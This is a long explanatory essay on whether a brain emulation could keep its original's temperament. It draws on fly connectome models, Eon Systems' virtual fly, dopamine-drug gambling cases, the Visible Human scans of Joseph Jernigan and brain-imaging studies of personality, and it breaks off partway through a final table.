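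Individual differences seemed to arise between the receptor neurons and the projection neurons. Churgin and colleagues built a computer model of this part of the brain, with 3,062 neurons and wiring from a real fly. When they randomly varied the density of the synapses between these two types of neuron, or the set of receptor neurons, the simulated flies differed in much the same way as the real ones. When they varied the local neurons, which connect different smell channels, the differences were much less like those between real flies.

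The release sites that contain Bruchpilot are visible under an electron microscope, so a good scan could count them. But in these experiments, recording a living fly's brain activity revealed more about its preference than measuring this one structure did. If the same is true of people, a scan made after the astronaut's death might miss things that recordings of her living brain would have shown. The comparison is tentative because the two measurements came from different flies and a full connectome contains much more than the density of one protein.

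### A working model of a fly's brain

The next step is to turn a connectome into a program. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, did this with a map of one adult fly's brain, which has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Their model treats every neuron as the same simple device. Its voltage rises or falls as signals arrive, drifts back to a resting level when they stop, and triggers a pulse if it gets high enough. Two equations describe this:

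dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V₀)) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

Here vᵢ is the voltage of neuron i, V₀ is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and gᵢ is the input from other neurons. The constants T (20 milliseconds) and τ (5 milliseconds) set how quickly the voltage responds and how quickly the input fades. Whenever a neuron j sends a pulse to neuron i, gᵢ changes by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between them. The change is positive if j excites other neurons and negative if it inhibits them. Neuron i sends a pulse when vᵢ reaches −45 millivolts, and then resets.

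The number of synapses and the software's prediction of which chemical each neuron releases both come from the scanned fly. The only value the team was free to adjust, 0.275, is the same for every synapse. The other constants come from earlier studies. If the scanned fly had unusually excitable neurons, the model would still give them the standard threshold. The builders of a human emulation would face the same problem.

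Despite its simplicity, the model did well. When the team activated the neurons that taste sugar, the signal spread to a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. This happened in every run with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 runs after the researchers shuffled the strengths of the connections. The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons thought to attract flies to food would inhibit feeding, and experiments with live flies confirmed this.

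In the largest test, the team used light to activate 106 types of neuron in live flies and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model had predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of them caused it. Of the other 95, only four did. The model was right about 95% of the time, but guessing "no movement" every time would have been right 87% of the time. Across all 164 tested predictions, 91% were correct. The figure drops to 84% without this experiment, in which most types of neuron caused no movement.

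Two simplifications in the model probably explain some of its errors. Every neuron is silent until something excites it, so activating a neuron that inhibits others has no effect when nothing else is active. The model also omits neuromodulators, and it failed to predict the role of one neuron that probably releases them. Shiu and colleagues warn that the model will do poorly on circuits where baseline activity or neuromodulators are important.

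The model's wiring came from one fly, but the team tested its predictions on others. The model succeeded because the circuits for feeding and grooming are much the same in all of them. The result is good evidence that wiring can explain behavior typical of the species, but a model that had lost everything peculiar to the scanned fly could have passed the same tests.

### The virtual fly of March 2026

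In early March 2026, the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked toward food, stopped to clean its antennae, and ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a body and produced several behaviors for the first time. A couple of days after the video, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, according to Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation.

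The company's later technical account is more modest. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the project as a combination of existing models. The brain is mainly the one that Shiu and colleagues built, and Philip Shiu was on the Eon team. The body is a published model with 87 joints in a program that simulates physics. The two exchange information every 15 milliseconds:

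1. An event in the virtual world, such as contact with sugar, activates the corresponding sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model calculates how the activity spreads.
3. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons and turns it into simple commands, such as to turn or walk forward.
4. Separate controllers move the body, which changes what the fly senses next.

The Eon team chose by hand how strongly the output neurons would affect the body. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain toward the body, and the virtual one uses only a handful. In earlier work, researchers had trained the walking controllers to imitate how flies walk. The brain model therefore influences where the virtual fly goes, but much of how it walks comes from those controllers.

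Critics quickly objected to the word "uploaded". *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* notes that the model seemed to have no equivalent of a spinal cord, and that the company had initially released a video without data or a written account. Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and was an adviser to Eon, said he had privately advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. He was not fully independent, but he had no obvious reason to play down the company's success. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that other experts privately agreed with him. Carboncopies called for the field to agree on what would count as success.

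Eon Systems now acknowledges many of the limitations. The company says that its virtual fly largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, and that the fly's vision has little influence on what it does. It also says that the project does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behavior.

That last limitation matters here because Linneweber and colleagues traced a fly's individual way of walking to its visual system. Even if the connectome accurately recorded the scanned fly's dorsal cluster neurons, their asymmetry would probably have little effect on the virtual fly's path. The virtual fly could therefore fail to walk like the original despite having the wiring responsible.

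### The missing test

There seems to be no record of how the scanned fly behaved when it was alive. Someone could use its connectome to predict how straight it walked, but could not check the prediction. The virtual fly eats sugar, as most hungry flies do, but nobody can say whether it resembles its original more than it resembles any other fly. Sandberg and Bostrom's fifth level, an individual emulation, requires that closer resemblance to the original.

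Researchers have now mapped several adult fly brains, and models built from two of them might well behave differently. To tell whether the models had captured real differences between the flies or just contained different mistakes, researchers would need to know how the two flies behaved.

For a proper test, researchers could record how ten isogenic flies walk between the stripes on several days, then map all ten brains and build a model from each. A second team, not told which model came from which fly, would put the models through a virtual version of the same test and try to match them to the flies. Guessing would give one correct match on average. The models would not have to match their originals perfectly, because the flies' own scores varied from day to day.

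Such a project would need much more data than researchers usually collect from one animal. Zanichelli and colleagues say datasets combining the structure and activity of the same brain are "exceptionally rare", and propose collecting them in worms, zebrafish and flies. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a large dataset of this kind, which combines the wiring of a cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex with recordings of about 75,000 of its neurons, made while the mouse watched videos. Researchers can use these data to test whether a model responds to images as that piece of cortex did, but not whether a model of the whole brain would keep the mouse's habits.

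Mapping a brain destroys it, so researchers must record an animal's habits first. Likewise, if nobody had measured how the astronaut behaved under pressure before her brain was scanned, nobody could check whether her copy was as composed as she had been, even if the scan were perfect.

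## Dopamine drugs and compulsive gambling: what a wiring diagram leaves out

A copy could have every neuron and synapse in the right place and still behave unlike its original, because brain chemistry also affects what people do. Some of the clearest evidence comes from the treatment of Parkinson's disease, which kills neurons that produce dopamine and makes movement slow and stiff. Many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that activate dopamine receptors. Some patients then begin to gamble, spend money or pursue sex compulsively.

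In AFP's *Pour les malades de Parkinson, le délicat sujet des effets secondaires* (2026), a French patient named Jean-Michel describes how this happened to him. He was diagnosed with Parkinson's in 2017 and took the agonist pramipexole. In 2023 he started playing online games on his phone. He was soon making up to 500 payments a month, of €50 to €100 each, and lost all his savings just before retiring. A psychiatrist eventually connected the gambling with the drug. In a more extreme case, a patient who had tortured cats escaped criminal responsibility in 2021 because a similar drug, ropinirole, had contributed to his behavior.

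### How often the drugs have this effect

In the DOMINION study, published in 2010, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues interviewed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada who were taking medication for Parkinson's. They found that 13.6% had at least one of four disorders: compulsive buying (5.7%), compulsive gambling (5.0%), binge eating (4.3%) and compulsive sexual behavior (3.5%). The rate was 17.1% among patients taking an agonist and 6.9% among the rest. It was about 7% among those who took only levodopa, the main alternative, which the brain turns into dopamine.

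Each patient had only one interview, so the study can't show whether the drug or the behavior came first. Doctors often prefer agonists for younger patients, and younger patients were more likely to have these disorders, which might explain part of the difference. The study also missed anyone who had already stopped taking an agonist and recovered. If the drugs were responsible, one would expect higher doses to carry a higher risk, but the study didn't find this.

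Corvol, Artaud and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, dealt with several of these problems by interviewing 411 patients every year for up to five years. At the start, 306 had no such disorder. The team estimated that 51.5% of those who ever took an agonist would develop one within five years, compared with 12.4% of those who never took one. The risk increased with the dose and the length of treatment. Only 55 of the 411 patients had never taken an agonist, so the 12.4% estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 5% to 30%.

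These rates are higher than DOMINION's partly because they include everyone who developed a disorder within five years, while DOMINION counted only people who had one when interviewed. But the disorders were also more common among these patients than in DOMINION at a single point in time. At the start of the study 19.7% had one, and after five years 32.8% did.

In Corvol and colleagues' study, the disorders gradually went away after patients stopped taking agonists. *Impulse control disorders and use of dopamine agonists* (Turcano, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) also reports substantial improvement when patients whose Parkinson's had begun by age 50 reduced or stopped the drugs. But some people can't stop, because their movement gets worse or they suffer withdrawal symptoms such as panic, depression and cravings. In a study of patients with electrodes implanted in their brains, stopping the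 agonists eased the compulsions but made apathy worse. So the same chemical system can apparently leave someone with too much drive or too little.

Parkinson's alone doesn't seem to cause the behavior. *Screening for impulse control symptoms in patients with de novo Parkinson disease* (Weintraub, Papay and Siderowf, 2013) compared newly diagnosed patients who had not yet taken medication with healthy people, and found impulse control symptoms about equally often in both groups.

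People who take the same drugs for pituitary tumors can develop similar problems. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders*, which covers research up to June 2026, found that their odds of having such a disorder were 2.39 times those of people not taking the drugs. The increase was clear for compulsive sexual behavior but not for gambling, where the plausible range included no effect. Many of these tumors suppress sex hormones, and the drugs restore those hormones, which may explain part of the increase in compulsive sexual behavior.

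### How a drug can turn a losing bet into an attractive one

The leading explanation is that a dose can be right for one part of the brain and too high for another. In the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, early Parkinson's damages the dopamine supply to the upper part, which helps control movement, more than the supply to the lower part, which responds to rewards. A dose that gets a patient moving again may therefore overstimulate the lower part. Common agonists also act strongly on a type of dopamine receptor concentrated there.

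This seems to change how people learn. In experiments, untreated patients learned normally from punishment but poorly from reward. Agonists reversed the pattern, so that patients learned more from their gains and less from their losses. A standard rule for learning by trial and error shows how this could affect a gambler:

new V = V + a(r − V)

V is what he expects to gain from a bet, r is what he actually gains, and a is the learning rate, which sets how far each result shifts his expectation. Suppose he bets €1 at a time, and wins €1 on 45% of his bets and loses €1 on the other 55%. He loses 10 cents a bet on average. If a is the same for wins and losses, V settles at around −€0.10, which is correct. If a is twice as large for wins, V settles where the average upward and downward steps balance:

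0.45 × 2 × (1 − V) = 0.55 × (1 + V)

This gives V ≈ €0.24. He now expects to gain from a bet that loses him money, even though he started with the same memories and wiring. Real gambling is more complicated, but the example shows how much can depend on a single setting in how a brain learns.

Learning also changes synapses, so a gambler's wiring changes over time. In one study, people who developed a disorder typically did so 23 months after starting the drug. By the time Jean-Michel's savings had gone, gambling had probably changed his brain too. A detailed scan might have detected those changes, but a model built from a scan taken before his treatment could not have predicted the gambling unless it also included the drug.

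Most people who take agonists never become compulsive gamblers, so something about the person also matters. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders* compared 613 Spanish patients with 179 other people. It found that patients with impulse control disorders were more likely to have been impulsive before they became ill. Valérie Mesnage, a Paris neurologist, told AFP that doctors may refuse to give the drugs to some younger people, mostly men, who drink, smoke and already gamble a little.

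The astronaut's copy could develop a similar problem without a drug. If its builders made the reward system slightly too sensitive, it might start with her caution and gradually learn to take risks she would have refused.

### What current scans can and cannot record

A bare connectome leaves out at least seven things that could affect conduct, and current scans capture some of them much better than others.

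| What the connectome omits | What it does | Whether current scanning captures it |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic strength | Sets how much one neuron affects another | Partly: the size of a synapse gives a rough estimate |
| Receptor types | Determine how a neuron responds to each chemical | Not with ordinary electron microscopy; chemical labels can show selected types |
| Neuromodulator levels | Change how whole circuits respond | No: they vary from moment to moment, and recordings in living brains cover few sites |
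| Gap junctions | Let electrical current pass directly between cells | Partly: they are small, and many large scans miss them |
| Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells | Support neurons and influence their signals | Shapes and positions, yes; effects on signaling, mostly no |
| Hormones | Carry signals between the body and the brain | No: someone has to measure them in the living person |
| Update rules | Determine how experience changes neurons and synapses | No: a scan shows the brain at a single moment |

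Electron microscopy also reveals very little about ion channels, which help determine how easily a neuron fires. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is hard to decide what to measure first because nobody knows which of these details matter.

Expansion microscopy, a tissue-swelling method that may make brain mapping cheaper, can fill some of the gaps. Technicians attach glowing labels to selected proteins, including receptors. They can label four to six kinds at a time, or about 20 if they stain the tissue repeatedly. The brain contains far more kinds, so a laboratory has to choose which ones to label before scanning. Scanning destroys the tissue, so the laboratory could not go back to label a receptor that later turned out to matter.

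A preserved brain can retain information that nobody yet knows how to read. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) discusses aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, in which technicians fix a brain with chemicals and then store it at very low temperature. The method preserves the wiring and the glia, and should also keep most proteins and fats for better scanners to examine later. But it stops all activity and lets the electrical and chemical differences across cell membranes run down. Even a better scanner could not show how the brain's synapses would have changed over the following week.

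### A copy that learns by slightly wrong rules

Most brain models so far have fixed synapses, so they can respond to what is happening now but cannot form lasting memories. Even a good one might therefore behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. A useful copy would need rules for how its synapses change, and its builders would probably get some of them slightly wrong.

A 2026 argument about what would happen then begins with the difference between fast and slow processes in the brain. Neurons exchange signals within milliseconds, and this signaling seems to withstand a lot of disruption, because people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still talk and reason. Lasting changes to synapses take minutes to weeks and depend on complicated chemistry, which drugs, hormones, stress and lost sleep can disturb. Benzodiazepines, for example, interfere with forming new memories, and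 some antidepressants alter how people process emotions.

According to this argument, a copy with slightly wrong update rules would still speak coherently, and people who knew the original would recognize it. But its learning, emotions and personality would drift over time, as they can in someone who takes a drug for years. Under the same argument, the errors could have a worse effect and push the copy into states that no living brain could enter.

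Agonists fit the milder prediction well. Jean-Michel could clearly describe what had happened to him, even though his spending was very out of character. But drugs are an imperfect guide to errors in update rules, because they also change how the brain works in the moment. A benzodiazepine, for example, can make someone drowsy within an hour. Dopamine affects what a person wants now and also helps the brain learn what to want later, and the gambling cases don't show how much each effect contributed.

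The claim that fast signaling is robust also sets a low standard. Gage could still talk and reason after his accident, and so could the schoolteacher with the tumor, but their conduct changed. The copy might behave badly from the first day if an error in fast signaling weakened its self-control.

A copy could also find it hard to notice its own drift. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* cites evidence that few patients report these problems unless someone asks. According to Vidal's *Sécuriser l'usage des médicaments dopaminergiques*, the French medicines regulator warns that the disorders can develop gradually without the patient knowing, and wants doctors to ask close relatives to help watch for them. Similarly, testers would be unwise to rely on the astronaut's copy to report that it had become reckless. They would have to follow its behavior for months,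 and allow for the changes that new experiences would cause even in a perfect copy.

### Do people differ mainly in their wiring?

According to the same 2026 argument, most differences between people lie in their wiring rather than their update rules. If so, researchers could work out the rules once and use them in every copy, with small adjustments for each person's genes. The copies of the astronaut and the offender would then learn in much the same way but start from different connections.

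Measured by quantity of information, the claim is probably right. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and a lifetime of experience has shaped them differently in each person. A short list of chemical settings could not record the astronaut's flights or what she learned from them. The fruit flies whose walking habits depended on a chance asymmetry in their wiring also support the claim.

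Temperament may be different, because one setting can affect millions of decisions. In the gambling example, changing the learning rate for wins reversed the gambler's view of a bet. The offender might have learned unusually little from punishment throughout his life. A copy with a standard update rule might start with his temper but learn to control it after its first few punishments, which would make it a poor copy of him.

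The evidence cited for the argument is also hard to reconcile with its claim. It includes a common genetic variant affecting an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, presented as a small chemical difference that influences how people think. If the variant does influence thinking, healthy people already differ in this part of their chemistry. In a study of newly diagnosed Parkinson's patients, genes accounted for an estimated 57% of the variation in who developed compulsive behavior on dopamine drugs. But genes influence both wiring and chemistry, so that result doesn't show which of the two explains the variation.

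The proposed solution is to read a person's genes, work out which versions of each protein she makes, and calculate her update rules from those. But the amount of each protein in a given cell also depends on her age, stress and past experience. In flies, recordings of living neurons predicted smell preferences better than the density of one synaptic protein did. Nobody has measured what share of the differences in human character comes from wiring, so it is a guess that most of them do.

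### Whether a generic body would do

Some chemicals that affect the brain come from elsewhere in the body, including sex hormones and cortisol, which the adrenal glands release under stress. Nerves also carry signals to the brain from a racing heart or a tight stomach. A copy's simulated body would have to supply these chemicals and signals, and it is unclear whether the builders could give every copy the same standard body.

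One reason to think they couldn't is that changes below the neck sometimes seem to change emotions. Some people with severe spinal cord injuries report feeling emotions less intensely. Surgeons occasionally cut or block nerves in the chest to stop excessive sweating, and a study of psychiatric patients who had this operation found that they became less fearful and less alert. Neither example is conclusive, because a spinal injury changes much else in a person's life and people with psychiatric illnesses may not respond as others do. But both suggest that a copy without realistic signals from a body might be calmer than its original, which could hide the trait testers were looking for in the offender.

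Koene (2006), in *Scope and Resolution in Neural Prosthetics*, thinks that including the nerves outside the brain probably matters less than how well the emulation is connected to whatever it interacts with. He reasons that anyone able to emulate a human brain could add those nerves with relatively little extra work. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise expected a model of body chemistry to be fairly simple, unless it had to include interactions between proteins. These are good reasons to expect that builders could supply a body, but they don't show that an average body would preserve someone's temperament.

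A standard model with personal settings might be enough. Doctors could measure the astronaut's hormones over several months and record how they changed when she was rested, frightened or short of sleep. Single blood tests would not be enough, because the brain and the glands continually affect each other. When an alarm sounds, her brain triggers the release of cortisol, which then acts on her brain. If her cortisol normally falls quickly but the copy's stays high for hours, the copy might handle the first emergency as she would but do worse than she would in the second.

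Builders could test how much this matters by running the same copy twice, once with the astronaut's settings and once with average ones. If the two runs differed no more than repeated runs with the same settings, a generic body would be good enough for the situations tested. Nobody can do this experiment yet, and neither side has direct evidence about temperament in an emulation.

### What survives when the brain goes silent

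Some major operations provide strong evidence that temperament doesn't exist only in the brain's ongoing electrical activity. If it did, it would be impossible to recover from a preserved brain. In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, surgeons cool the patient and stop the flow of blood, and the brain's electrical activity temporarily ceases. According to *Structural brain preservation*, this has no major effect on long-term memory or personality. Avalanche survivors whose hearts stopped in the cold can also recover without losing either.

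Long-term memories also seem to survive a temporary halt in making new proteins. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite experiments in which blocking protein production during or shortly after training disrupted a memory, while blocking it six or more days later did not affect recall. Worms, which have only about 300 neurons, have kept learned behavior after researchers froze and revived them, although *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* notes that nobody has independently replicated this result.

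These findings make it likely that lasting traits depend on something durable in the brain, but they do not show that it is the wiring alone. A patient who wakes after surgery still has the same receptors, glia, genes and glands, and all resume working together. A copy built from a connectome would have none of these unless its builders added them.

Even the visible structure can change in the cold. Chilling mature neurons of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, makes their dendritic spines disappear. Many synapses form on these tiny bumps. The spines return in the same places when the tissue warms up, so something else must preserve their positions. A scan made before they return could miss connections that the living brain would have restored.

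### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed neuroscientists in 2024 about how the brain stores long-term memories and whether someone could recover them. Of the 312 who responded, 33 were specialists in the physical basis of memory and 279 were listed in the programs of a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

| What the survey asked | Result |
|---|---|
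| Do long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and their strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details? | 70.5% agreed |
| Could someone in principle read at least one specific memory from a static snapshot of a whole brain, including its molecules? | 45.6% agreed and 32.1% disagreed |
| Would a brain successfully preserved by aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation keep enough information to decode some long-term memories? | Median probability 41% |
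| Could an emulation reproduce an animal's memory-based behavior, given a map of its brain and recordings from other members of its species? | Median probability 40% |
| Could it do so given a map and recordings from the same animal? | Median probability 62% |

The 70.5% figure does not support the idea that a wiring diagram is enough. The statement was only that memories depend "primarily" on connections, and it included their strengths as well as their layout. When asked which features someone would have to measure to extract a memory, a majority of respondents included the types and locations of at least some individual molecules.

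Respondents also disagreed more than the medians show. Answers to the question about preserved brains clustered around 10% and 75%, so relatively few people gave an answer near the median. The memory specialists were more doubtful than the conference group, at 30% compared with 50%, but there were so few of them that the difference could easily be due to chance.

The rise from 40% to 62% is especially relevant to copying individuals. The 40% figure is for builders who know how neurons typically behave in that species, and the 62% figure is for builders who also know how this animal's neurons behave. Respondents evidently thought that recordings from the individual animal would supply something that a map and general knowledge could not. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly all individual differences are visible in the wiring, though recordings could also help builders correct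 mistakes in the map.

The results are opinions, and only 12.1% of the specialists and 7.3% of the conference group responded. People who find emulation interesting may have been more willing to answer, although the invitation did not mention emulation. Co-author Emil Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in preserving people for possible revival.

The survey also did not distinguish memories of events from learned skills and habits, which may depend on different mechanisms. It asked whether a copy could reproduce behavior based on long-term memory, such as finding the way through a maze. Someone could answer yes and still doubt that the copy would stay as calm as the original in the maze.

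## The digitized body of an executed murderer, and what brain scans reveal about character

Joseph Paul Jernigan is the nearest real counterpart to the violent offender in the earlier example. Texas executed him for murder in 1993, and researchers then digitized his whole body, including his brain. The images are much too coarse to show his neurons. Scans of living people can record brain activity, but researchers have spent decades trying to read intelligence, personality and criminal tendencies from them with limited success. The scans may miss the relevant detail, so this limited success doesn't show that the traits are not in the brain to be copied.

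### How Jernigan became the Visible Human

In 1981 Jernigan and an accomplice were burgling a house in Texas when the owner, 75-year-old Edward Hale, discovered them. Jernigan killed him and spent the next 12 years in prison. He died by lethal injection on 5 August 1993, aged 39.

The National Library of Medicine, a US government institution, wanted to publish detailed images of one male and one female body. It hired anatomists at the University of Colorado, who needed bodies free of injury and serious disease. According to Gawrylewski's *The Visible Human*, a body also could be no more than six feet tall, 20 inches wide and 14 inches deep. Few people who die young enough to be suitable leave a body in good condition. Hildebrandt, Champney and Cornwall's *The Visible Human Project* reports that the anatomists found suitable candidates among death row prisoners in Texas who had decided to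 donate their bodies. Lethal injection had made the men's organs unusable for transplants.

Jernigan reportedly agreed to the donation after talking to a prison chaplain, as Harvard's Countway Library recounts in a note on the images' origin. He signed the consent form himself, and the state's anatomical board passed his body to the Colorado team. Accounts of his motives differ. He may have wanted to spare his family the cost of burial, to do some good after a life of crime, or to become famous.

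The project meant to keep him anonymous, but reporters identified him after the time, place and manner of his death became public. Hildebrandt and colleagues ask whether a man sentenced to death can consent freely. Anyone who proposed to upload a prisoner would have to answer the same question. They could hardly promise anonymity either, because the copy would remember the prisoner's life.

The body reached the laboratory about seven hours after the execution, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dead Killer Becomes Online Body of Knowledge*. The team scanned it, froze it, and spent nine months cutting it into one-millimeter slices and photographing them. The National Library of Medicine's *The Visible Human Project* gives 1,871 cross-sections. Other accounts differ slightly. For example, Hollon's *A Double Life for a Very Visible Human* gives 1,878, and the Exploratorium's *Visible Human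 Revealing Bodies* gives 1,862.

The images proved useful for anatomy. The National Library of Medicine's *Advances in Surgical Planning and Cancer Screening To be Announced* (1996) describes surgical simulators built from them, and researchers who used the images to confirm the discovery of a facial muscle. The images also preserve some of Jernigan's individual features. For example, the slices show that he had no appendix.

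### What one image element covers

Each pixel is 0.33 millimeters across and the photographs are 1 millimeter apart, so one pixel represents about 0.11 cubic millimeters of tissue (0.33 × 0.33 × 1).

The cubic millimeter of human cortex that researchers mapped in 2024 shows roughly what such a block contains. Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, counted 57,180 cells in 1.05 cubic millimeters, including 16,087 neurons, and their software detected about 150 million synapses. At that density, one image element covers:

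- about 5,900 cells, of which about 1,700 are neurons
- about 16 million synapses

These figures are only a rough guide to Jernigan's brain, because the sample came from the temporal lobe of a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy, and neuron density varies between regions and probably between people. The library later rescanned the original film twice as sharply, with pixels 0.17 millimeters across, but each element still covers about 4 million synapses.

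The photographs record one color for each element, using 24 bits of data. Recording only whether each of 16 million possible synapses was present would take 16 million bits, and a working model would also need data on which cells each synapse connected and how strongly. No software could recover that information from a single color. *The visible human male* (Spitzer, Ackerman and colleagues, 1996) gives the size of the whole male dataset as 15 gigabytes. The images of the mapped fragment of cortex, which is the size of a crumb, take up 1.4 petabytes, or about 90,000 times as much.

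The dataset also contains nothing that would make the body act. Victor Spitzer, who led the Colorado team, predicted that doctors would one day be able to give the virtual Jernigan a heart attack or a torn ligament. Software can simulate these using general knowledge of how hearts and ligaments work. It could not predict from the images how Jernigan would react when a homeowner surprised him, because the images don't record the parts of his brain that his reaction depended on.

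Jernigan's case is therefore not evidence against the argument that a faithful copy would keep its original's traits. The scan doesn't satisfy the second and third premises, because it captures neither the relevant brain states nor their dynamics. The case shows that a "digital copy" of a person can be accurate enough for surgeons to practice on and still contain nothing of the person's character.

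### Recognizing someone from a brain scan

Functional MRI follows activity in a living brain by tracking blood oxygen, which rises and falls with the activity of nearby neurons. Its images are even coarser than the Visible Human photographs of a frozen brain. In a typical recent study, each element of the scan was a cube 3 millimeters on a side. At the density of the mapped cortex, such a cube contains over 400,000 neurons and about 4 billion synapses, and the scanner recorded one combined signal for all of them every 2.5 seconds.

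Even so, these signals are distinctive enough to identify people. Finn, Shen and colleagues (2015), in *Functional connectome fingerprinting*, showed this with a method that works as follows:

1. Software divides each person's brain into a few hundred regions and averages the activity within each one.
2. For every pair of regions, it calculates the strength of their functional connection, the same measure of correlated activity that lesion network mapping uses.
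3. The full set of these correlations makes up the person's profile.
4. Researchers take a profile from one scanning session and compare it with everyone's profiles from another session. The most similar profile counts as the match.

The method picked the right person out of 126 healthy young adults with up to 99% accuracy, according to Scientific American's *"Brainprints" Pick Out an Individual from the Crowd*. Byrge and Kennedy (2019), in *High-accuracy individual identification using a “thin slice” of the functional connectome*, found that as few as 40 of the 64,620 connections in a profile could be enough to identify someone, and that no particular connections were essential.

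Mantwill, Gell and colleagues (2022), in *Brain connectivity fingerprinting and behavioural prediction rest on distinct functional systems*, tested whether the features that make a brain recognizable also make the person who she is. They first used brain scans to identify people from a group of 339, with about 97% accuracy. Then they used the same kind of scan to predict 30 psychological and physical measures, checking the predictions on people whose data they had not used to build the model. They succeeded to some degree with 12 of the measures. For fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.22.

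None of the 185 connections most useful for predicting fluid intelligence was among the 358 most useful for identifying people. The team also tried to predict intelligence, vocabulary and grip strength from the identifying connections alone, and failed all three times.

A fingerprint on a glass can likewise show who held it without showing whether he was angry. The connections that identified people tended to be those that varied most between them, and a feature can vary a lot without much affecting what anyone does. The team measured only a limited set of abilities, so its results don't rule out a link with other traits. But they show that accurately identifying people from their scans is no evidence that the scans have captured their abilities.

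This matters for Sandberg and Bostrom's fifth level of success, at which a copy's brain activity is closer to the original's than to anyone else's. A model of the astronaut's brain might pass a fingerprinting test with 40 well-chosen connections but still get other connections wrong, and her composure could depend on those.

### Predicting intelligence and personality

Small studies have often reported strong links between a brain feature and a trait. Many of these links were probably accidents of sampling. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (2022), Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues examined three datasets totaling about 50,000 people. They looked for correlations between brain measurements, such as the thickness of the cortex or the connection between two regions, and scores on tests of thinking or questionnaires about mental health.

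In their main analysis of 3,928 children, the typical correlation was 0.01. Only the strongest 1% of correlations were above 0.06, and the largest that also appeared in a separate group was 0.16. Yet WashU's *For accuracy, brain studies of complex behavior require thousands of people* points out that published papers routinely report correlations of 0.2 or more.

The explanation is that brain imaging studies are small, typically with about 25 participants. At that size, a measured correlation can easily be off by as much as 0.5 in either direction, so a true correlation of 0.06 might appear as a strong positive link in one laboratory and a strong negative one in another. Journals are more likely to publish the striking results. Marek and colleagues found that only about 5% of statistically significant links from groups of fewer than 500 people held up in a second group of the same size. With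 nearly 2,000 people, the figure was still only 25%.

These numbers are for one brain feature at a time. A model that combines many features usually does better, as it did for Mantwill and colleagues. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) therefore argue in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* that researchers don't always need thousands of participants. They are addressing how many people it takes to find a reliable link, and a reliable link can still be too weak to tell us much about one person.

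Leon Ooi and colleagues (2025) found in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies* that predictions also improve with total scanning time, whether researchers scan more people or scan each person for longer. They estimate that sessions of about 30 minutes are the best value on average.

Personality has been harder to predict than thinking ability. *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* (Jajcay, Tomeček and colleagues, 2026) tried to reproduce nine links that an earlier team had reported between brain networks and two traits, extraversion and neuroticism. The earlier team scanned 71 people and ran so many statistical tests that about 10 should have come out positive by chance. Jajcay and colleagues scanned 84 people and confirmed none of the nine links. When they applied the earlier team's lenient standard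 to their own data, they got a similar number of positive results, but for different links. No links remained after they applied a common correction for multiple tests.

Their study was large enough to detect links as strong as those the earlier team had claimed, but too small to detect much weaker ones. By the formula they used, a study would need nearly 1,000 people to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1. So they say their results don't disprove a link between personality and brain networks, and suggest that any link is subtler than earlier reports implied.

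Noisy measurements account for some of the weakness, but probably not most of it. Random error makes a correlation look smaller than it is, in a way that researchers can estimate:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scan × reliability of the test)

Reliability is how well repeated measurements of the same person agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the children's data, it was 0.48 for functional connections and 0.90 for the thinking test. The square root of the product of these two numbers is about 0.66, and multiplying a true correlation of 0.3 by it gives a measured correlation of about 0.2. Better scanners could recover that difference, but 0.3 is still low. The thickness of the cortex can be measured with a reliability above 0.96, yet it is still a poor predictor of differences in thinking ability between healthy people.

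### What a correlation of 0.2 means

The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.2 accounts for 0.2² = 0.04, or 4%. Suppose a scan's predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with IQ. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so if you guessed the average for everybody, you would typically be off by about 15 points. With the scan, the typical error would fall to 14.7 points.

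Another way to judge a correlation is to pick two people at random and use the scan to guess which of them scores higher. If both quantities follow a bell curve, the chance of being right is:

½ + arcsin(r) / π

For r = 0.2 this is about 56%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. The table shows the same two calculations for results from people and from the fruit flies whose walking habits depended on a chance asymmetry in their brains.

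| Link | Correlation (ignoring sign) | Variation accounted for | Correct when ranking two at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical link between one brain feature and one trait (Marek and colleagues) | 0.01 | 0.01% | 50% |
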